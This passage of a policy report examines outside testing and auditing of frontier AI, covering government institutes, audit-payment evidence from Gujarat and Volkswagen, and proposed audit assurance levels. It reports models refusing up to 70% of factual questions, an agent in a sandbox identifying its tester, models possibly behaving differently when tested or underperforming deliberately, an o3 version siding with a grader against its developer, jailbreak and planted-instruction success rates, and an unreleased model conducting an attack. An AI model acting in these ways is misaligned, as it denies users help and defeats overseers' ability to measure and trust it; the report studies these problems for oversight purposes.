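| Astra's safeguards protect against harmful hacking | None from these tests, because the classifiers were off | Untouched |
| Astra is below the "High" level for AI self-improvement | None from these tests | Untouched |

OpenAI had its own evidence for the claim about scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model might behave better in everyday programming and worse when stuck on a hard hacking problem, and a user would want to know about both.

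UK AISI confirmed claims that models are dangerous far more firmly than any claim that they are safe, because tests show only the minimum a model can do. A central tester can therefore offer only limited help to a company that wants an official certificate of safety.

The public also got the results late. OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra about three months before the Zero Energy report, and had published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) two weeks before the report. UK AISI may have told OpenAI much earlier, but the public could not use the findings to judge the decision to release.

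### The American institute

The US counterpart also began in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included acting as industry's main point of contact in government, making voluntary agreements with developers, and assessing foreign as well as American AI systems.

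That September CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. The American models did better on almost every benchmark. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

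Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI's report found no backdoors or spyware and presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat. He is right that being easy to jailbreak is different from being malicious, and a company hosting the model could add filters that CAISI's copy lacked. But one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also downloadable, which weakens the complaint that CAISI compared open models only with closed ones. The security results are useful to anyone planning to build an agent on DeepSeek's models. The presentation is harder to defend, because the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI, and readers could not easily separate the measurements from the trade policy.

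In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI lists no further joint assessment with CAISI up to 26 October. Its own cyber team wrote *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the full Zero Energy report. An American company could keep its promise of an outside auditor or evaluator under the White House Accord without involving CAISI.

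### Should everyone rely on one tester?

Few people can build a realistic company network and then judge an AI system's attack on it, and it would be wasteful for every evaluator to spend five months on its own equivalent of Zero Energy. But these experts' work can be shared without concentrating them in one institute. Other evaluators can use Inspect for free, and private companies have experts too.

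Governments also have classified knowledge of weapons and attackers, which they can use to design better tests. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, so they would have to trust the government's claims instead of the company's. Independent experts with security clearance could review such tests, and the institute could publish as much of the design as is safe. Outsiders know about the set-up error in Zero Energy only because UK AISI disclosed it.

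A related worry is that politicians can change an institute's name, its priorities and the tone of its announcements, as the American case shows. Defenders of government testing can reply that private evaluators also face pressure, from donors or from the companies that give them access. Legal independence would help, as would publishing the choice of models and benchmarks before testing begins. Having institutes in several countries would also help if each reached its own conclusions.

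A model without its safeguards is dangerous, which is a reason to give it to as few testers as possible. But concentrating testing in one institute makes it an attractive target. A thief who broke in might find the tests and unpublished weaknesses in several companies' safeguards. One well-guarded site is probably easier to defend than 20 poorly guarded ones, but UK AISI's July incidents show that good security cannot be taken for granted. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Testing models on the developers' servers would at least prevent a thief who broke into the institute from stealing the weights.

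A government institute has more bargaining power than a small nonprofit. It can ask for classifiers to be disabled, and a company can't easily replace it with a more lenient tester. But as long as access is voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can offer less next time. UK AISI had limited time for some of its work on Astra and could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors can follow the model's actions over many steps. It depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access, but it still published an unfavourable finding about Astra. Governments could make access compulsory, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand it in some cases.

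### Two evaluators with one blind spot

A central tester's mistakes become everyone's mistakes. Adding a second evaluator helps only if it makes different ones.

Suppose models contain 100 dangerous flaws, and 20 are of a kind an evaluator's methods cannot detect. The evaluator also misses 5% of the other 80, or 4, by bad luck, so it misses 24 in total.

A second evaluator with the same methods and blind spot would also miss the 20 undetectable flaws. Of the other 80, both evaluators would miss only 5% of 5%, or 0.2. Together they would still miss about 20, so the second evaluator would catch fewer than four more flaws, and even a hundred evaluators of this kind would miss 20.

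If the second evaluator is just as fallible but its mistakes are unrelated, each flaw has a 24% chance of escaping either one and a chance of 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, of escaping both. The pair misses about 6 flaws. In general, if a share s of flaws lies in the common blind spot and each of k evaluators independently misses a share m of the rest, the share that escapes them all is

s + (1 − s) × m^k

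More evaluators shrink only the part after the plus sign.

Real evaluators fall somewhere between these cases. Irregular, a security testing company, also ran its own tests of Astra's hacking ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports an average success rate of 59% on long scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports UK AISI's finding of a large advance, but the two organisations have worked together on how to test hacking ability, so they may share some assumptions. Sharing tools can create the same problem. UK AISI ran its simulations of Astra with a version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic originally released for anyone to use. If models learn to recognise environments that Petri generates, every evaluator who depends on it will be misled in the same way.

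### Tuning to a known test

Having a single tester makes results comparable. UK AISI ran The Last Ones on many models, so its results show that performance rose from one model to the next. The risk is that developers learn to do well on the test rather than on what it is supposed to measure.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Companies like to advertise the resulting ranking. The paper found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and found that training on such data could improve a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. The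 site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a way to learn which versions people prefer.

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody trains on the test. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has some random error, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

Much of this does not apply to secret government tests. Developers do not normally see the questions, and a company that wants to look safe has little reason to seek the highest hacking score. UK AISI also published its own figures on Astra, so OpenAI could not choose which of them the public saw.

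Repeated exposure is still a problem. Developers can read UK AISI's papers, and they hear about weaknesses before release so that they can fix them. A developer that hosts the model during a test may also be able to record the questions, unless the agreement forbids it. UK AISI based its Astra scenarios on incidents that the whole industry knew about. OpenAI has good reason to train its next model not to repeat them, but a better score would then show only that this particular failure had become rarer. Help Net Security quotes the institute as calling the detection of novel failures "an urgent and open technical question".

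Models may learn to recognise the tester. In April, UK AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and despite countermeasures the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. If a model behaved well only when UK AISI tested it, the results would mislead everyone who relied on them. The institute can reduce these risks by replacing its scenarios often, but each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with older ones.

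### Keeping other testers in the field

A company that has an official test result may see less need to let other outsiders test its models. Other researchers can still work alongside a central institute, but developers have limited time for outside testers and will usually put a government first.

Independent researchers can already test public models, but many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher could lose an account or face a legal threat. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) propose that developers promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules. They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Software companies have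 long had similar arrangements for security bugs.

These protections would bring in many people with different ideas about what might go wrong, which is the best way to catch problems that testers with the same assumptions would all miss. They would not give those people access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards, so they cannot replace UK AISI's testing.

A shared third-party runner could let more researchers test models. They would send their private tests to this neutral body, which would run them on models from several developers and return the scores, without showing developers the questions or giving researchers direct access to the models. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, does part of this by hiding half of the roughly 24,000 prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark. Because every test would go through one body, a theft or technical mistake there could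 affect all of them. But the runner would not impose one view of what is dangerous, because many different researchers would choose the questions.

Competitors can also test each other. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on many of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. It also found them less resistant than o3 to some jailbreaks.

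Each company had the skill to find faults in its rival's models and a commercial reason to look for them. Each also knew its own models better, which made the comparisons uneven. The exercise covered models already on sale, and either company could have declined to take part. Rivals may also go easy on weaknesses they share, and neither company has much to gain from showing that the whole industry's methods are inadequate.

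## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from pollution, car and financial audits

An auditor whose client can dismiss it has a reason to please the client. Measuring how much this distorts audits is hard, because someone has to find the correct results separately. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed how some of the plants got their auditors and checked whether those plants then polluted less.

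### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons each year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. The system had sensible safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

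Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At prices this low, many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. This pattern suggests that auditors often invented a figure just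 under the limit without measuring anything, even when the true figure was lower. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

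1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. The engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. The typical re-check came ten days after the audit visit.
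4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by comparing each reading with its re-check:

(auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the scores. A perfect match scores zero, and an auditor who reports too little pollution gets a negative score.

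### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems, and these firms reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms volunteering for the experiment. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, where auditors put 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

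About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution surveyed separately. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the estimated reduction larger, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

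The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) similarly argues that AI audits can build trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences.

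### Which parts of the package worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because the researchers introduced all three together. They had too few plants to test each one alone.

Pay for accuracy began a year later. At that point, the pollution reported by auditors working under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else may have changed at the start of the year. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped on their own. In the comparison group, auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their clients.

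Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip measurements if the fee does not cover them. This is plausible, and it implies that copying only one part of the reform probably would not bring the same 80% improvement. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the re-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

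### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditing has had similar trouble with much larger and more prestigious firms. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies the following year.

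The wish to protect its reputation does not always keep a large auditor honest. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal to lose, but it was still dishonest about Enron.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their audit clients, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay their own auditors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited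 party hired the auditor directly.

Later research suggests that client payment still matters in credit ratings, which the Act left largely alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Koivula and Tlaie refer to research finding that such incentives bias financial audits in management's favour. Both results are reasons to doubt that oversight alone removes the conflict of interest, though neither shows how much the Act helped.

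### Volkswagen

Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did much the same automatically by recognising when the car was being tested.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed, in one case up to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models until it explained the emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating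 software.

The Gujarat reforms would not have caught this. The laboratories correctly measured what the cars emitted during the test, and a randomly assigned, well-paid laboratory would have got the same result. A completely independent evaluator can still be wrong if the product behaves differently during the test, as AI models may when they recognise that they are being tested.

The university's researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because the cars were on sale. AI evaluators can test a public model in the same way, but the closest equivalent to measurements on the road is the record of how people and companies actually use the model, which the developer holds. Outsiders cannot independently test a model that only the developer uses. The regulators could also keep Volkswagen's next cars off the market until the company explained itself, a power that most AI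 evaluators lack.

### How AI evaluators make their living

METR's donations let it refuse payment from the companies it assesses. CNBC (2026) compares its roughly $71 million in new commitments with the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. The figures are not fully comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than before. It still employs fewer than 50 people full-time. According to NPR, METR also refuses payment from AI companies' employees, which prevents a company from paying it through its staff.

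METR does accept non-cash help. Its *Featured Research* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its work. Free tokens are less tempting than cash because staff cannot take them as personal income, but an evaluator may come to depend on them for other research.

Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding in August, CNBC reports. If much of its revenue comes from companies whose models it ranks, it will have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to ask whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

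Accenture's work for Anthropic most resembles Andersen's position at Enron. Anthropic pays directly for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and says it does so because the work is important and urgent. Another part of Accenture has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that Faculty's evaluators are lenient, and Faculty is not certifying Anthropic's safety as Andersen certified Enron's accounts. But Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, and NPR's sources say that AI evaluation has no common rules on how evaluators and companies should work together. Anthropic says that funding should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

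Conflicts can also arise from careers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years, until 2022. She told Time, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her case shows why banning former employees would be a mistake, since they know how the companies work and may be their toughest critics. Koivula and Tlaie raise two better-founded worries. Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job there later. Disclosing the shares solves part of the first problem, and keeping those evaluators off that company's assessments solves the rest. A cooling-off rule would help with evaluators who hope for a job.

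The price of Gujarat's audits also suggests checking whether an AI evaluator had enough resources to do the work. SecureBio had four days with Astra, far short of the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. Money can be just as limiting. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator describes wanting to test whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed this and suggested letting the model look for flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it is a poor way to run a test after the Hugging Face attack.

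### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Money is available quickly | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Donors | The evaluator proposes, but the developer must agree | No fee depends on the developer | Donations can stop, and donors have their own priorities |
| All developers, through a levy | A common fund | No single developer controls the fee | The industry may influence the fund |
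| The state | A public body | The law can require access | Politicians can change the priorities |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk | It may be unable to cover a catastrophe |

Lawmakers have so far tended to let developers pay for their own audits. An Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The policy nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license the organisations that check AI companies. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but Gujarat also licensed its auditors. Licensing does little good if developers can choose the most lenient licensed auditor and nobody repeats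 a sample of its work.

A levy comes closer to what worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. They calculated in 2025 that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. At that rate, $142 billion of spending would raise $71 million, as much as METR's recent commitments. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

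Under their plan, the fund would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body. If contributions stay voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessor could threaten to leave, so a legally required levy would work better. The companies are also discussing a body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and is funded mainly by their fees and fines. An AI version could spread the cost in the same way, but the industry would need to have little say over its budget and staff.

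Boiler insurance is an encouraging precedent, because an insurer that pays for explosions has a reason to inspect carefully. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection organisations. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible assessments. But unlike a boiler explosion, which damages one site, a failure of a widely used AI model could harm people in many countries at once. Insurers also have little reason to look for harms that the developer would not have to pay for, so this approach needs strong liability law.

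Random assignment would be harder to copy than central payment. Gujarat had 34 to 42 active audit firms in the study, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them specialise in biology or hacking and could not do each other's work. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments lasting longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about its client, as it certainly would with an AI company. A fund could still choose evaluators at random from those qualified in each field, keep them for two or three years and have another team repeat part of their work.

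### Where pollution is a poor guide

Air pollution has an agreed measuring method and a legal limit. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. If their readings differed widely and systematically, somebody was probably cheating. Model alignment has no agreed unit, instrument or limit. Two honest evaluators can test the same model with different scenarios and reach different conclusions, and nobody can say which one deserves the bonus. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they would learn to use the same methods and miss the same problems.

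The comparison works better for narrower claims. A second team can check whether a monitoring system was running on a certain day, whether a list of incidents is complete, or whether a published jailbreak still works. It can also recount how often the model cheated in a sample of transcripts. Two competent teams should agree on the answers, so random re-checks and paying auditors for accuracy could work much as they did in Gujarat.

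For alignment, a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention may be more useful than re-checks. In it, the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Researchers could similarly train an AI model to have a hidden bad habit, mix it in with ordinary models and pay evaluators for finding it. Alignment tests normally lack a known right answer, and this would supply one. It would measure the evaluators' skill and effort, although a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

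Gujarat's plants also had to accept their auditors. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, although about 30% of the plants in the study still submitted none in a given year. Most AI developers can lawfully refuse an evaluator or offer worse terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. The evidence from METR's reviews supports him, because the main problem there was that Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, not that METR invented favourable results. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove their financial reason to be lenient, but it would not give them access to the company's records.

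## A proposed scale for audits: the four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. A company could truthfully announce an outside audit whether the auditor queried one model for three weeks or had access to all the company's records for years. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such audits apart.

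Miles Brundage, the first of the paper's 48 authors, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched alongside the paper in January 2026. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is a think tank that runs pilot projects and does not plan to become a large auditor. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of their models and donations from some of their other employees, which METR refuses. One of its funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in more audits because they would help insurers set prices.

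### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as both verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. If audits only verified claims, a company that claimed very little could hardly fail.

This would apply to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. An audit would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would not cover broad changes to society, such as the gradual loss of human skills.

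An auditor can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public model and misses a riskier one elsewhere. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to the system in use.
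- Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but help somebody who splits it between several.
- The public product is secure, but the storage for the model's weights is not. A thief could then run the model without any of the company's filters.

Anthropic's contractor chats are another example. They ran for 11 months without the usual filters, and an auditor who tested only the public product would probably have missed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Computing power that the company cannot account for may point to an undisclosed model. Auditors also need to know who wrote each internal document and what incentives the writer had.

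A model can also change during training in ways that a test of the final version does not reveal. MINT Research describes an experiment by Apollo Research on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo has proposed that outsiders assess whole training runs, including the data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Each response might be reasonable on its own, but repeatedly training a model on reasoning that looks better can create the kind of pressure METR asked Anthropic about in its pilot review. An assessor would need the records of those decisions to notice the pattern.

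### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence | What the auditor assumes about the company | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Its formal statements are mostly true | No glaring problem in this system |
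| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of the main systems; samples of logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents | Repeats of some company tests; comparison of decisions with policy; a check that the tested model is the one in use | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; safety-related internal messages; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, full accounts of computing power, review of major decisions as they happen | It may conceal things, but it has not corrupted the monitoring | Claims hold across the company, with no hidden training run above an agreed size |
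| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus short-notice visits to data centres | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, several independent audit teams | It may use great resources to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to catch a company that lies well. The two higher levels aim to catch deliberate deception too. All four levels rate the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so someone who hears only that a company "has an AAL-3 audit" doesn't know what the audit found.

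The rules on independence also become stricter. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors should have income from several clients and observe cooling-off periods. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay them, and an oversight body should see their unredacted reports. MINT Research reports that Brundage has also suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". This would address the main problem in Gujarat while still having companies pay for their audits.

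Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that have, in the past year, built a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and the protection of trade secrets. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

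The proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain. They are about $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that no internally used model has crossed its cyber threshold without the required safeguards. An auditor would have to find out which models the company uses internally, which of them have crossed the threshold, and when their safeguards started working. The auditor should also define the claim's terms before looking at any evidence. A model used only in a hacking test, as in the Hugging Face attack, may or may not count as "internally used". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that people can disagree about which safeguards a framework requires.

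At AAL-1, the auditor would spend a few weeks on one model. The work would include running hacking tests with the filters off, reading a summary of the safeguards and interviewing the people in charge of them. For any other models, the auditor would mostly rely on a list from the company, and a dishonest company could leave its strongest model off. The auditor could conclude that the model it tested had no obvious problem, but could not verify a claim about all of the company's models.

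An AAL-2 auditor would have months to repeat some of the company's own hacking tests and ask people in different departments which models they use. It would be especially useful to compare the date a model came into use with the date its safeguards were switched on, because the model may have run for weeks without them. A dishonest company could defeat this check by postponing the test that would show a model had crossed the threshold. It could also keep a model out of its records. If the company had 40 internal models, one of which broke the rule, an auditor who picked ten at random from a complete list would have a 25% chance of picking the offending model. If the company left that model off the list, the chance would be zero, even if the auditor examined every model listed.

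At AAL-3, the auditor could test each new model before staff began to use it, and could search for hidden models by checking whether the company's logs account for all its computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 99%, the remaining 720,000 chip-hours are enough to run 1,000 chips all month. That is probably too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it might be enough to train an existing model further for hacking. Switching off a safeguard needs no extra computing power, so the auditor would also need a continuous record of which safeguards were running. To cheat, the company would have to corrupt that record, use chips the auditor did not know about, or collude with the auditor.

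At AAL-4, several teams would check the evidence separately, inspectors would arrive at data centres without warning, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Technical proofs would show which programs had run on which chips. The company could still deceive auditors with a trick that nobody had thought of. It could also exploit weak tests of the model's hacking ability, because a perfect record of which model ran does not show how dangerous the model is. If the model deliberately underperformed on tests, or the company set its danger threshold too high, the safety claim could pass an AAL-4 audit and still mislead the public.

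### AVERI's pilot with Google

AVERI's 2026 pilot tested a way to give auditors more access without exposing either side's secrets. Evaluators who query a model on the developer's servers usually have to reveal their questions. Developers are even less willing to hand over their weights. According to MINT Research, the pilot's technical report notes no known case of an outside evaluator receiving unencrypted frontier weights to keep a test secret.

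In July and August, AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using unused questions from AILuminate, the safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The evaluation had four main steps:

1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run.
2. Hardware attestation let them check that a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer in Google's cloud, was running this code.
3. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights entered the enclave, and the model answered the questions.
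4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the process. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts the pilot, in which both sides had secrets to protect, with a 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI that used the old public model GPT-2 and a sample of public biology data.

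The pilot showed that such an evaluation is feasible. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned something about the method but not whether Gemini was safe.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on behalf of Google DeepMind that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the questions. The technical report is more cautious, noting that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's proprietary code and knowingly accepted this. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders cannot independently rebuild the operating system behind it. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, although the exercise was meant to remove that need.

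The pilot was also small. It used a single chip, whereas larger models need many chips working together. Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family and had been generally available for about a year, so it probably did not count as frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition. Based on Nvidia's measurements, encryption should slow the computation by less than 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which may get cheaper if companies can reuse contracts.

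AVERI took no payment for the work, Brundage said, though Google DeepMind is among the companies that give it free use of their models.

### Where the year's arrangements fit

Only the first placement in the table comes from Brundage and colleagues. Most of the other arrangements came after their paper, so the remaining placements are judgments based on the published terms.

| Arrangement | Level | Reason |
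|---|---|---|
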